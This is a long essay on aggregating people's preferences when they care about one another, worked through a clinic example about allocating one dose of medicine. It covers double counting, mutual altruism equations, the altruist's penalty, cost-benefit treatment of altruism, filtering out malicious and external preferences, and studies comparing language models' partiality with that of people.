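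### How far to trust the survey

Some respondents seem to have got the question backwards. In 11 per cent of decisions the closer person got less than half, and people who gave most to strangers in the survey were oddly unlikely to say they had recently helped one. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers were the reverse of what people meant, and they flipped the answers of 6.8 per cent of respondents. Changing data this way is uncomfortable, but they also published the original answers, and nearly all their results hold without the change.

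After that correction, people who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave everything to the closer person. This link between answers and conduct is weak, but there is little reason to expect a very strong one, because helping strangers depends on how much a person cares about others in general, which the survey is designed to leave out.

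The wording can also mislead. Boyer Kassem and Duchene criticise an earlier American survey with very similar questions in *How to properly measure moral universalism*. If respondents expect a dollar to do less for an American than for someone abroad, they may give the American more just to make the real benefits equal. And if they have to imagine a foreigner with an American income, they may not consider the poorest countries at all. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply mainly to the question about foreigners and hardly affect a choice between a cousin and a stranger from the same country.

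### Whether language models can stand in for people

Interviewing a whole town is slow and expensive, so a designer might instead have a language model predict what people want, or answer in their place. This is safe only if the model's answers reproduce people's partiality. Two papers from 2026 offer evidence on this, but both tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

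*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents models with someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of seriousness. For each case, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" They used several wordings of each case, for a total of 1,296 prompts, and tested six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

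The models answered that reporting was right in more than 90 per cent of cases, and that they would do it themselves about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. On every question, the models chose reporting less often when the culprit was closer to the witness, but closeness affected the predictions far more. In one case, a witness's best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. The model o3-mini answered that reporting him was right, because friendship should not outweigh the duty to act, but that people would not do it, because of loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend.

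The researchers also counted the moral words in the models' explanations, using a standard dictionary that groups them into categories such as fairness, care and loyalty. Loyalty's share of these words rose strongly as the relationship got closer in the predictions about people, while fairness's share fell. The changes were smaller and less consistent in the answers about what is right and what the model would do.

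This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because the dictionary counts "family" and "kin" as loyalty words, so an explanation that merely repeats who the culprit is will score higher when he is a relative. However, the researchers found similar patterns when they used a trained classifier instead of counting words. The repetition also can't easily explain why the three questions gave different results, since the culprit was the same person in each.

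The models may still be wrong about how often people report crimes. Four annotators judged whether the crime in each of 80 cases *should* be reported. The models' predictions ranked those cases in much the same order as the annotators' answers, though the rates differed by about a quarter on average. But the annotators' answers are not evidence of what witnesses do. The predictions also varied greatly between models. Four versions of an open model called OLMo predicted reporting rates ranging from about 11 to 78 per cent on the same prompts.

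*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats the gap between the models' predictions and their own decisions as an inconsistency, but I don't think it is one. A person can believe that most drivers speed and still keep to the limit. The culprit in these prompts was also the witness's brother or friend, not the model's, so the model had less reason to be loyal. The gap matters if a designer asks these models what they would do and takes the reply for what people want. The designer would then conclude that people care much less about loyalty than the same models predict.

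### How strongly closeness changes the answer

Sauter and Schirmer compared models with people more directly. They took dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good purpose, and rewrote many of them so that the person who benefits is close to the person deciding. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In the rewritten version, the hostages are "your family". Sauter and Schirmer measured how much the probability of choosing to break the rule changed.

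The study tested 22 models, asking each one every question 60 times while varying the wording and the order of the two options. It also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so nobody could compare the version about a stranger with the version about a relative.

People chose to break the rule about 57 per cent of the time when no close relationship was mentioned, and 69 per cent of the time when someone close to them would benefit. They responded less to vivid descriptions of suffering, and less still to an explicit statement of the good consequences. Most models responded most strongly to the consequences, and on average they responded least to closeness.

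| | Rise in rule-breaking when someone close benefits (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek models | 7.2 |
| OpenAI models | 6.7 |
| Anthropic models | 5.8 |
| Meta models | 4.9 |
| Mistral models and models built on them | 4.5 |
| Qwen models | 3.1 |

The figures for people come from 20 dilemmas and those for models from 108, so the comparison is not exact. With so few dilemmas, the true figure for people could be from about 5 to 19 points, and the bottom of that range overlaps with the models' figures. The survey's dilemmas also covered only four rules, those against killing, taking away freedom, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty. But the models' average rise was between 4 and 8 points for each of these rules, so the choice of dilemmas probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

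The people in the survey were also unusual in that most were European and under 35. They were asked to go with their gut feeling, and more time to think might have made them less partial, or more sure that they owed their families something.

Larger models responded more like people. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, showed an average rise of 10.7 points, but only two models of known size were that large, both from DeepSeek. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, showed a rise of only 4.7 points, or 3.3 when it reasoned step by step before answering. Sauter and Schirmer found more generally that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the rules more closely and responded less to context. This suggests that training affects the gap at least as much as size does.

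A model that is as partial as people on average could still be a poor stand-in for them, because it might be partial in the wrong cases. People were much readier to break a law for a parent than for a stranger, while many models reacted weakly or inconsistently. The researchers ranked the 20 dilemmas by how much closeness changed people's answers, and then by how much it changed each model's. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.47 for the best model, 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT-5.1. Correlations based on 20 dilemmas are rough, but these give no reason to think that the models can tell which relationships matter to people in which situations.

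Engineers can also change how partial a model's answers are. Sauter and Schirmer took a small Llama model's internal activity on the family version of a dilemma, subtracted its activity on the stranger version, and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. The result was a direction inside the model that corresponds roughly to "this is someone close". Adding more of it while the model was working made closeness change the answers more, while subtracting it shrank the effect and eventually reversed it. The model lost only 1 to 3 percentage points on general tests.

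A designer could use this method to make a model as partial as the townspeople, but would first have to interview at least some of them to find out how partial they are. A model adjusted to match people's choices about hostages might still not match their choices about medicine.

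## When care for others is counted more than once

Once the clinic's system has estimated how much everyone cares about everyone else, its simplest option is to add up everyone's whole utility, including the part that comes from caring about others. Ben's treatment then scores 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 and Carl's scores 12, so Carl gets the dose. But Ben loses only because Dan resents him. If Dan moved away, Ben would win by 15 to 12, although Carl would still gain more from the medicine. If Dan stayed and an aunt with a care weight of 0.2 for Ben moved to town, Ben would win by 13 to 12.

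So the result depends partly on how many people like each patient, which is the double counting Dworkin objected to. The effect can be much larger when people care about each other, as families do.

### Five relatives or twenty loners

The LessWrong post *what we talk about when we talk about maximising utility* starts with a married couple. The husband values his own happy life at U and his wife's at U + 1, while she values her own at U and his at U + 1. Their two lives then add up to 4U + 2, more than the total for four people who value their own lives at U and care little about anyone else.

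In the comments, the post's author proposed a harder case. A rescuer can save either a family of five or twenty people with no close relationships. All twenty-five want to stay alive with equal strength, S. Each family member would die for any of the others, so each wants the family to survive with a strength of more than 5S: S for their own life, and more than S for each of the other four. The family's total is therefore more than 25S, while the other twenty people's total is 20S. A rescuer who maximises the total will save the family and let the others die.

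The author found this very strange, and I think most people would. It also doesn't require extreme devotion. If each relative has a care weight of w for each of the others' lives, the family's total is 5S(1 + 4w), which exceeds 20S when w is above 0.75.

The author also considered measuring a desire by how strongly someone feels it. People facing their own death may already feel about as strongly as they can, so danger to their whole family would add little. A relative's desire would then be no stronger than a loner's, and the twenty would win. One commenter found this closer to the right approach, but not because feelings have a limit. The commenter wanted each person to have a fixed amount of influence to spread over everything they care about, which is the idea behind an equal vote budget.

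Another commenter denied that any double counting occurs, because people have preferences between whole states of the world, such as the one in which the family lives, and the sum includes each person's preference once. This commenter thought the real problem was that the numbers assigned to different people's preferences have no common scale. If a loner's wish to live were assigned a value of 500, for example, a single loner would outweigh many families.

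The commenter is right that no preference enters the sum twice, but one relative's survival adds to five people's utilities, while a loner's survival adds only to the loner's own. Whether that is unfair is a moral question that a more careful description of the sum can't answer. The commenter is also right about scales, but the author had already assumed a common scale, including in the treatment example, and the sum still favors the family on that scale.

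### When care is returned

The relatives in that example care about each other's survival, but people who love each other usually want more than that. Ana wants her son Ben to be happy, and his happiness may depend partly on hers. Their utilities then depend on each other.

We can write this for any number of people at once. Let p be the list of everyone's personal utilities, U the list of their total utilities, and A a table of care weights, in which the entry in row i and column j is how much person i cares about person j. Then

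U = p + AU

Moving AU to the left gives (I − A)U = p, where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. So

U = (I − A)⁻¹p

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) uses this inverse to work out how a change in one person's situation affects everyone else through the whole network of feelings. For two people with care weights a and b for each other, the formula becomes

U₁ = (p₁ + a·p₂) / (1 − ab)

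U₂ = (p₂ + b·p₁) / (1 − ab)

In *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom set a puzzle about a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other. Suppose a plate of spaghetti is worth 3 to Romeo, and each has a care weight of 0.5 for the other. Juliet gains 1.5 from his pleasure, he gains 0.75 from hers, she gains another 0.375 from that, and so on. The gains shrink quickly, and the totals settle at 4 for Romeo and 2 for Juliet, so the plate adds 6 to the sum even though only Romeo eats it and it is worth 3 to him.

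If both care weights are 1, the amounts never shrink. *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) gives the example of two people who care only about each other. The equations then reduce to U₁ = U₂, so any number satisfies them as long as both people have the same one.

With even larger weights there is a solution again, but it is absurd. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) considers two people with care weights of 2 for each other. If we serve Romeo his spaghetti, the formula gives −1 for him and −2 for Juliet, which would mean that a dinner he enjoys makes them both miserable.

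For two people who care about each other, the equations work only if the product of their care weights, ab, is less than 1. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) extends the analysis to larger groups using the theory of matrices with a dominant diagonal. A simple sufficient condition, though not a necessary one, is that each person's care weights for everyone else, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1. A mother with a care weight of 0.5 for each of three children has a total of 1.5, but the equations still work if the children care about her a little. They break down if each child has a care weight of 0.7 for her, even though such a family is not unusual.

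Care weights measured in experiments with money are far above the limit. On the social discounting curve with the made-up value of 0.05 for k, the weights for the hundred people closest to someone add up to about 35. People's feelings can still be coherent, because the experiments measure the end result of all the mutual caring. When Ana gives up money so that Ben can have some, her choice already reflects any pleasure he will get from her pleasure. A designer who used the measured weights as the entries of A would therefore count the mutual part twice.

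That mistake could decide who gets the dose. In the treatment example, Ben cares only about himself. Suppose instead that he has a care weight of 0.5 for his mother, Ana. If people care only about each other's personal gains, nothing changes, because Ana has no personal stake, and Carl still wins by 12 to 11. If they care about each other's total utility, Ben's treatment is worth 13.3 to Ben, 6.7 to Ana and −5.3 to Dan. The sum is 14.7, so Ben gets the dose because he cares about his mother.

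Yet Ben wants the same things in both versions, because dividing by 1 − ab just multiplies all his utilities, and all of Ana's, by 4/3. As with any change of scale, nothing either of them could do would reveal which version is right. The commenter who blamed the lack of a common scale was therefore partly right.

Bell and Keeney argued in 2009 that a person's utility should include only what others get for themselves, partly to avoid double counting. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve the equations directly, without following the endless exchange of pleasure. This removes the need to follow the exchange, but Romeo's dinner still adds 6 to the sum. Their model works well for finding what each altruistic person wants, but they do not try to determine what is best for everyone.

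### How much each person's own wants end up counting

Salehi-Abari and colleagues proved that, however people care about each other, adding up their total utilities is the same as adding up their personal utilities with unequal weights. A person gets more weight the more others care about her, and more still if those others are themselves well loved.

They illustrate this with four people choosing between options a, b and c. Two like a best, one likes b best and one likes c best. The person who likes c best has a weight of 1.4 if people care only about each other's personal preferences, and 2.36 if they care about each other's total utility. If we give each person's favourite two points and their second choice one point, then multiply the points by that person's weight, the scores are as follows.

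| Option | Everyone counts equally | Care for others' personal preferences | Care for others' total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| b | 4 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| c | 3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Each way of counting has a different winner. In the last column, the winner is the favourite of one of the four people, and the other three rank it second or last.

Salehi-Abari and colleagues think group decisions should take account of such feelings. In their simulations, decisions that ignored these feelings were often worse for the group. But they judged decisions by adding up total utilities, so the simulations cannot show that total utilities are the right thing to add up. They probably are when four friends are choosing a film, since a film that the best-loved person hates will spoil the evening for everyone. Adding up total utilities is harder to accept when the decision is about who gets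 medicine.

### The altruist's penalty

If a person's weight depends on how much others care about her, then her own kindness raises other people's weights more than hers. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the problem with an example of five siblings. One of them, Primus, has a care weight of 0.2 for each of his siblings, while the other four have a care weight of 0.1 for each of theirs.

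Demski did not calculate how much each sibling counts in the sum, but it follows from the equations above. Call Primus's weight P and each other sibling's weight s. If Primus gains one unit, it counts once for him. Each of the four others also gains a tenth of a unit, which counts at that sibling's own weight. So

P = 1 + 4 × 0.1 × s

A unit for Secundus counts once for himself, then 0.2 at Primus's weight, then 0.1 at the weight of each of the three others:

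s = 1 + 0.2 × P + 3 × 0.1 × s

The solution is P ≈ 1.77 and s ≈ 1.94. If Primus cared no more than the others did, all five would have a weight of 1.67. His extra care raises everyone else's weight, and it raises his own by a smaller amount because the others care about him.

Demski's proposed remedy was to let care reach only the other person's personal preferences, so that nothing comes back. It removes one unfairness. When care reaches total utilities, Secundus ends up giving Primus's personal gains a weight of about 0.161 and Tertius's about 0.176, because Tertius has Primus's affection behind him. Under the remedy he gives both of them 0.1. But when we add up all five siblings' utilities, the penalty is still there:

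| | Weight of Primus's own wants | Weight of each other sibling's own wants |
|---|---|---|
| Care for others' total utility | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| Care for others' personal preferences | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Suppose the family has one present to give, worth 20 to Primus or 19 to Secundus. With equal weights, Primus would get it. Under either version of the sum, Primus's kindness means that Secundus gets it instead, by 36.8 to 35.5 or by 28.5 to 28.

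Demski thinks this is unfair. He sees utilitarianism, the view that we should do what is best for everyone taken together, as the natural result of people forming coalitions that benefit their members. He wants a coalition's rules to be fair to each member as they were before they decided to care about the others. A rule that leaves the kindest member worst off fails that test. It also favours a perfectly selfish member, who gets help from the altruists and gives nothing back.

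A commenter on Demski's post argued that the penalty is correct. Helping the others already gives Primus some of what he wants, so a system that tries to satisfy everyone's preferences has less reason to attend to Primus's own. The commenter also objected to the remedy, because someone who cares about a friend's preferences presumably cares about what happens to the people that friend loves, and leaving this out misrepresents what that person cares about. Demski agreed with this, but said he did not know how to balance it against the unfairness.

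They also disagreed about incentives. Demski worried that people would have a reason not to become altruists. The commenter replied that this concern belongs in a theory of how to act, not in an account of what people value. It may make sense to reward someone who decides to care about the group for strategic reasons, but someone who cares about it for its own sake is not asking for a reward.

I think the commenter is right about what follows from maximising total satisfaction. Primus does benefit from his brother's present, though if we count personal gains he gets only 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, when he could have had 20. But a real system has to find out how much Primus cares about his brother, and he has a reason to understate it. If he convinces the system that his care weight is only 0.1, he gets the present and is better off even by his true, more generous preferences.

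Ana has a reason to exaggerate how much she cares. With her true care weight of 0.5, Carl gets the dose by 12 to 11. If she claims 0.7, Ben's treatment scores 13 and Ben gets the dose instead. A system that adds up whole preferences would therefore encourage Primus to understate his care for others and Ana to overstate hers, and their claims would be very hard to check.

### Why economists often leave altruism out

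Governments have faced a version of this problem for decades. In cost-benefit analysis, economists add up what people would pay for a project, such as a safer road, and compare the total with its cost. They have to decide whether the total should include what people would pay for other people's safety.

How care for others is counted can change the result a great deal. In a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, people were willing to pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the United States. The questions were hypothetical, and people may have exaggerated. But even a very small care weight for each stranger can add up to a large total over millions of people.

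Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, explains the usual answer with a couple, Alice and Bob, who keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month, they can rent a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. If all of these amounts count, the two rooms are worth $300 a month and the couple should take the apartment. If only what each wants for themselves counts, the rooms are worth $200 and they should not.

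Suppose they split the extra rent r equally. Each gains a room worth $100 and pays r/2, so each has a personal gain of 100 − r/2. Each also cares half as much about the other's gain as about their own. Alice's total gain is therefore

(100 − r/2) + ½(100 − r/2) = 150 − 3r/4

which is positive only if r is less than $200. Bob's is the same. At $250 each of them loses $25 personally and also regrets the other's loss, so the apartment that seemed to be worth $300 leaves both of them worse off. The mistake was to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge without counting her regret that he has to pay for it.

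The argument does not depend on an equal split. Let n₁ and n₂ be two people's personal gains from a project after paying their shares of the cost. If their personal benefits add up to more than the cost, they can divide it so that n₁ and n₂ are both positive, and then both want the project however much they care about each other. If the benefits add up to less than the cost, n₁ + n₂ is negative however they divide it, so at least one of them loses. Any gain to the other is smaller than that loss, so it cannot make up for the loss unless the loser cares more about the other person than about himself. An economist can therefore tell whether some division of the cost would suit both people without knowing how much they love each other.

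This proof works only for two people. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives a counterexample with three. Two parents are considering buying their child an expensive toy, worth 10 to the child. Each parent would lose 9 by paying half the price. The parents don't care about each other, but each cares about the child as much as about themselves, so each comes out ahead by 10 − 9 = 1. All three want the toy, although their personal gains add up to 10 − 9 − 9 = −8.

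Adding up only personal gains would forbid something that everyone affected wants, which violates the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem. Bergstrom explains why such cases arise. If the parents could give the child the 18 directly, without losing any of it, all three would prefer that to the toy. When people have not yet made all the gifts that would please everyone, even a rather wasteful project can look good because it replaces some of the missing gifts. Bergstrom shows that if no such gifts remain, and under some technical assumptions, personal values alone are enough to determine whether a small increase or decrease in a public good could benefit everyone. Large changes can still be exceptions.

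All this assumes what economists call pure altruism, in which Alice cares about how well off Bob is by his own standards, money included. People are not always like that. Suppose that the couple are buying fire alarms for their rooms, with the same numbers, and that Alice wants Bob to be safe but does not mind what he pays. Her gain is now

(100 − r/2) + 50 = 150 − r/2

which is positive up to $300. Here the full $300 is the right figure. This agrees with a more general result by Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, who showed that, within a utilitarian framework, official values of safety should take full account of what people would pay for others' safety if and only if they care about nothing else in the others' lives.

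Alice's concern adds more to the total when she cares about less of Bob's life, because she then counts the benefits to him but not the costs. If she also cares about his bank balance, but proportionally less than about his safety, the right figure lies between $200 and $300.

People who answer surveys may not know which costs to assume. Bergstrom gives the example of asking how much a household would pay for a 10 per cent increase in the number of whooping cranes. Someone could take this to mean a gift that would achieve the increase on its own, or a tax that everybody like them would have to pay, and an altruist would probably name a much larger sum for the gift. In a follow-up to one wildlife survey, about 40 per cent of respondents said they had been thinking of their fair share. An AI company that asks users what they want from a chatbot can expect the same confusion if it doesn't say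 who will have to give something up.

To apply both results to the clinic, suppose that Carl owns the dose and would sell it for anything above 12, and that money is worth the same to everyone. Ignoring Dan, Ben would pay up to 10. If his mother, Ana, cares about how well off he is overall, the two of them can still raise at most 10, so Carl keeps the dose. Every unit Ben pays makes him worse off, which reduces what Ana would pay, and once he has paid 10 she would pay nothing. If Ana cares only about Ben's health, she will pay up to 5 whatever Ben pays, so together they can offer up to 15 and buy the dose.

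But the clinic gives its medicine away. If Ben gets the dose, he pays nothing, and the loss falls on Carl, whom Ana does not care about. Ana then has no regret to cancel her 5 units, so the economists' argument gives the designer no reason to leave them out. Bergstrom says that cost-benefit analysis can show only whether a project could be made to benefit everyone, and that choosing between one person's gain and another's loss takes a further judgement. He also reports that Paul Milgrom held that only people's private values should count, while Michael Hanemann replied that values that come from concern for others are as legitimate as any other.

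## Choosing which preferences to leave out

Milgrom and Hanemann disagreed about whether to count kindness. Few people would argue as hard for counting Dan's grudge against Ben, yet in a plain sum that grudge decides who gets the dose. *Filtering* means leaving some preferences out before combining the rest. Goodin called it laundering preferences, in a 1986 paper that Goodin later reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. Some filters remove only malice, while others remove every preference about other people. At the clinic they give opposite answers:

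| What the system counts | If Ben gets the dose | If Carl gets the dose | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 | 12 | Carl |
| Everything except malice | 10 + 5 = 15 | 12 | Ben |
| Personal preferences only | 10 | 12 | Carl |

Carl wins in the first row only because of Dan's grudge, but in the last row because the medicine would do him more good.

### Leaving out malice

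In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) retells Sen's example of what a total of utilities can leave out. Suppose a government takes money from a rich man and gives it to a poor man. Now suppose it instead lets the poor man torture the rich man, and the poor man enjoys it. If each man ends up with the same utility either way, anyone who judges by utilities alone must call the two outcomes equally good. To tell them apart, we have to know where the utility came from. The clinic's system would likewise have to know why Dan loses 4 units if Ben is treated.

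In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the social sum, even if a fully informed person would still feel them. He argued that utilitarians help others out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. In Harsanyi's view, someone like Dan still belongs to the moral community, but the spiteful part of his personality does not. If Dan fell ill, his need for medicine would count as much as anyone's.

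Some utilitarians thought this exclusion unnecessary. J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we dislike sadism because sadists do harm. R. M. Hare argued that in real life malicious desires are never strong enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. Chang replies that they don't need to be strong if enough people have them. Suppose driving a family out of town would reduce the family's welfare by 1,000 units and raise each bigot's by half a unit. With more than 2,000 bigots, driving the family out would increase total welfare. Counting the bigots' pleasure at a tenth of its strength only raises the threshold to 20,000. Chang therefore wants to exclude such preferences completely.

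Hare also hoped that people would give up harmful desires if institutions refused to satisfy them. That may be true, but it seems a poor reason to protect the family, who would deserve protection even if the bigots never changed.

The proposal for AI systems in Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* is a single line, which is to "zero out" negative altruism such as sadism, pride and envy. In the treatment example, Dan's care weight of −0.4 would become 0. The rule is easy to program once someone knows the weights, but it does not remove all the effects of envy. Suppose Dan wants money for itself and also wants to have more of it than Ben. If d and b are the two men's gains, Dan's utility might be

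d + 0.4(d − b) = 1.4d − 0.4b

Setting the weight on Ben's gains to zero leaves 1.4d, so Dan's wish to outdo his neighbour still makes his own claim 40 per cent larger.

A more serious problem with Harsanyi's list is that people can have just reasons for wanting something bad to happen to someone else. Dan may resent Ben because Ben cheated him, and a woman may want her attacker in prison. People also often dismiss demands for higher taxes on the rich as envy, and a system that accepted this description would favor the rich regardless of the merits. Harsanyi knew that he had no general test. He mentioned that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had tried to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests without finding a clear criterion, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

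Dan could also evade the filter by presenting his dislike of Ben as a liking for Carl, since only one patient can have the dose. If he claims a care weight of one third for Carl, Carl's treatment gains 4 units and wins by 16 to 15. Dan prefers Carl by 4 units whether he dislikes Ben or likes Carl, so we cannot tell which is true from his choice between the two patients. But we could ask him whether he would rather give Ben the dose or throw it away, because he would have no reason to throw it away if he merely liked Carl.

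### Leaving out kindness too

A ban on malicious preferences would still leave some worrying ones in the sum. Chang describes a white man who gets no satisfaction from the misfortunes of black people. He may even enjoy their success, but he enjoys the success of other white people more, because he identifies with them more easily. He would not want a law school to leave a place empty just to keep a black student out.

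Very mild favouritism of this kind can have large effects. Suppose a town has 800 people from one ethnic group and 200 from another. Everyone has a care weight of 0.001 for each member of their own group and 0 for everyone else. A scholarship would be worth 10 to a candidate from the majority and 12 to a candidate from the minority. If the system counts everyone's affection, the totals are

majority candidate: 10 + (800 × 0.001 × 10) = 18

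minority candidate: 12 + (200 × 0.001 × 12) = 14.4

The majority candidate wins, even though nobody in the town wishes anyone harm and the minority is just as loyal to its own members. To win, a minority candidate would have to gain more than 15, which is one and a half times the rival's gain.

Dworkin wanted to exclude kind external preferences as well as hostile ones, because counting kind ones can also give some people an unfair advantage. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, he imagines a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. A constitution that gave her preferences double weight would be plainly unfair. But a constitution that gave everyone's preferences equal weight could favour her just as much, because it would also count her admirers' wishes on her behalf.

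Dworkin also argued that a utilitarian who counts such preferences contradicts himself. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, while a Nazi believes that some people's deserve less. Utilitarian officials therefore have a duty to defeat the Nazi's theory, and cannot also have a duty to satisfy preferences based on it, as they might satisfy someone's taste for poetry.

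Chang thinks this argument excludes both too much and too little. It would require utilitarians to ignore the political preferences of everyone who accepts a rival theory, even one that is hardly bigoted, such as Rawls's theory of justice. But it does not apply to simple affection. Ana wants her son Ben to get well without holding any theory that his preferences deserve extra weight. Her wish, like a taste for poetry, does not contradict utilitarianism.

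The Nazi case doesn't strictly involve a contradiction either, because an official can think a belief false and still count the disappointment of the people who hold it. Chang objects that such an official becomes partly a political pollster. He sacrifices some people's interests to theories he rejects, simply because those theories are popular.

Chang still agrees with Dworkin about what to exclude. Chang thinks a utilitarian sum is meant to show equal concern for everyone, so it should not include interests that consist in unequal concern. Excluding these interests would keep nepotism and tribalism from influencing public policy. The position is consistent, but it assumes that the system should be impartial, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

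Chang reports that Goodin thought choosing to combine people's preferences already limits which preferences we can count. A natural way to complete the argument is to appeal to respect for persons. If we consult people's preferences because we respect them, acting on a wish to degrade one of them would defeat the purpose. That is a good reason to ignore the preferences of the bigots who want the family out of town. It gives us little reason to ignore Ana's preference, because she degrades nobody by wanting her son to have the dose.

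The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested a similar filter, which would exclude external preferences only if they deny people's equal worth. But some objectionable preferences would pass. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, pointed out that someone can think it immoral for women to do certain jobs without thinking women are worth less than men.

Harsanyi changed his mind about altruistic preferences. In the essay that excluded malice, he still counted them among people's personal preferences, and he expected most people to care more about family and friends than about strangers. Under that rule, Ben gets the dose. In 1988, according to Chang, Harsanyi endorsed Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, including altruistic ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he again wrote that we should certainly exclude external preferences from the social sum. Under this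 later rule, Carl gets the dose.

### Whether the filter undercounts generous people

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart challenged Dworkin's idea of equal concern in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). According to Chang's summary, Hart suggested that if equal concern means giving weight to what people want, then ignoring people's external preferences undercounts those people. Baker similarly called this exclusion "half counting". Dworkin later explained that he had used "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

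Hart's complaint seems especially strong on behalf of generous people. Suppose Ruth cares about Sam's gains as much as her own, while Sam cares only about himself. The filter keeps everything Sam wants but drops much of what Ruth wants, so she seems to have less say than he does. Yet she may not get less of what she wants. If r and s are their personal gains, Ruth's whole utility is r + s, which is exactly what the system maximises after filtering. Counting everything would instead give

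(r + s) + s = r + 2s

so Sam's gains would count double, which is the altruist's penalty again. By her own generous standards, Ruth does better if the system ignores her generosity.

This works only because Ruth cares about everyone equally and wants for Sam what he wants for himself. Ana cares about Ben and not about Carl, so the filter may deny her what she wants most. The filter also excludes a father's preference that his grown son stop drinking, because the son does not want to stop.

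Excluding external preferences does the most damage when people care about those whose own preferences the system doesn't count. Suppose a system serves only the town where the retired teacher gives to her malaria charity. The children abroad who need bed nets enter the sum only through her concern for them, so if the system filters that out, they count for nothing. The same applies to animals and future generations, unless the designers count them directly. Anyone who wants to exclude external preferences should therefore consider carefully who the principals are.

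Dworkin's filter would also remove some preferences about a person's own life. He excluded the wish to consume less so that other people can have more, because that wish depends on a moral or political theory. Chang objects that, by this reasoning, a planner should ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling and try to make them recycle less. Hanemann similarly noted that when economists estimated demand for fish, none proposed leaving out the Catholics who ate it from a sense of duty.

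Chang would therefore filter only people's wishes about other people's lives, not their wishes about their own, whatever the reasons behind them. An AI assistant should respect a vegetarian's refusal of meat even if she refuses it for the animals' sake, but the filter would apply to her wish that her neighbours stop eating meat. Similarly, if Ana were ill and owned a dose herself, she could give it to Ben, because the sacrifice would be hers.

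A filter can also override what everyone wants. In the earlier example of a father and daughter who both wanted her to have the medicine, a system that counted only personal preferences gave it to him. Chang would give unanimous preferences priority over the filter. Fairness rules exist to protect people, so they should apply only when preferences conflict and someone wants their protection. The father does not want that protection, so the daughter gets the medicine. The outcome at the clinic stays the same, because Carl wants the dose and has no reason to give up his claim. Chang admits that welfare rules of this kind break some conditions that social choice theorists often impose, but they can still rank every option consistently.

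### A mother's grief

If Ben goes without the dose, Ana may lie awake for months. Because the sleeplessness is hers, it is unclear whether a filter on external preferences should remove it. Dworkin did not specify what counts as a personal good. Chang points out that a broad definition would let us describe any external preference as personal, and suggests that Dworkin meant something narrower, perhaps a person's own sensory or physical experiences. Sleepless nights and grief seem to fit this narrower definition.

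Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A person feels sympathy when someone else's fortunes affect her own psychological welfare. She acts from commitment when she cares about something for moral or political reasons that do not depend on how she will feel. Ana's grief is a form of sympathy. But she may also feel a commitment to Ben because she thinks she owes him her help, and she would still want him treated even if she would never learn what happened to him.

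Suppose 3 of Ana's 5 units are grief, and the other 2 are concern for Ben that would remain even if she never learned the outcome. If the system counts only the grief, Ben's total is 13 and he gets the dose. He would get it with any amount of grief above 2 units, so the decision depends on how the system divides Ana's love for her son into grief and concern. If Harsanyi was right that parents mainly want their children's happiness and not their own pleasure in it, the concern could be the larger part. The rule would also give less weight to a mother who copes well with her loss than to one who is devastated by it, even if they love their sons equally.

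Dan can appeal to his feelings too. If Ben's recovery would make Dan miserable, that misery is as much a part of Dan's life as Ana's grief is of hers. Bernard Williams described a prejudiced majority that finds even knowing a minority is present very disagreeable, and asked whether such unpleasant experiences should count at all. In Sen and Williams's collection, the economist James Mirrlees suggested that we could ignore some people's unhappiness about others when those people could simply decide not to be unhappy. Ana cannot stop grieving at will, but some prejudiced people may be unable to stop feeling disgust at will either. A system that counts grief but not spite therefore needs to exclude malice as well as external preferences.

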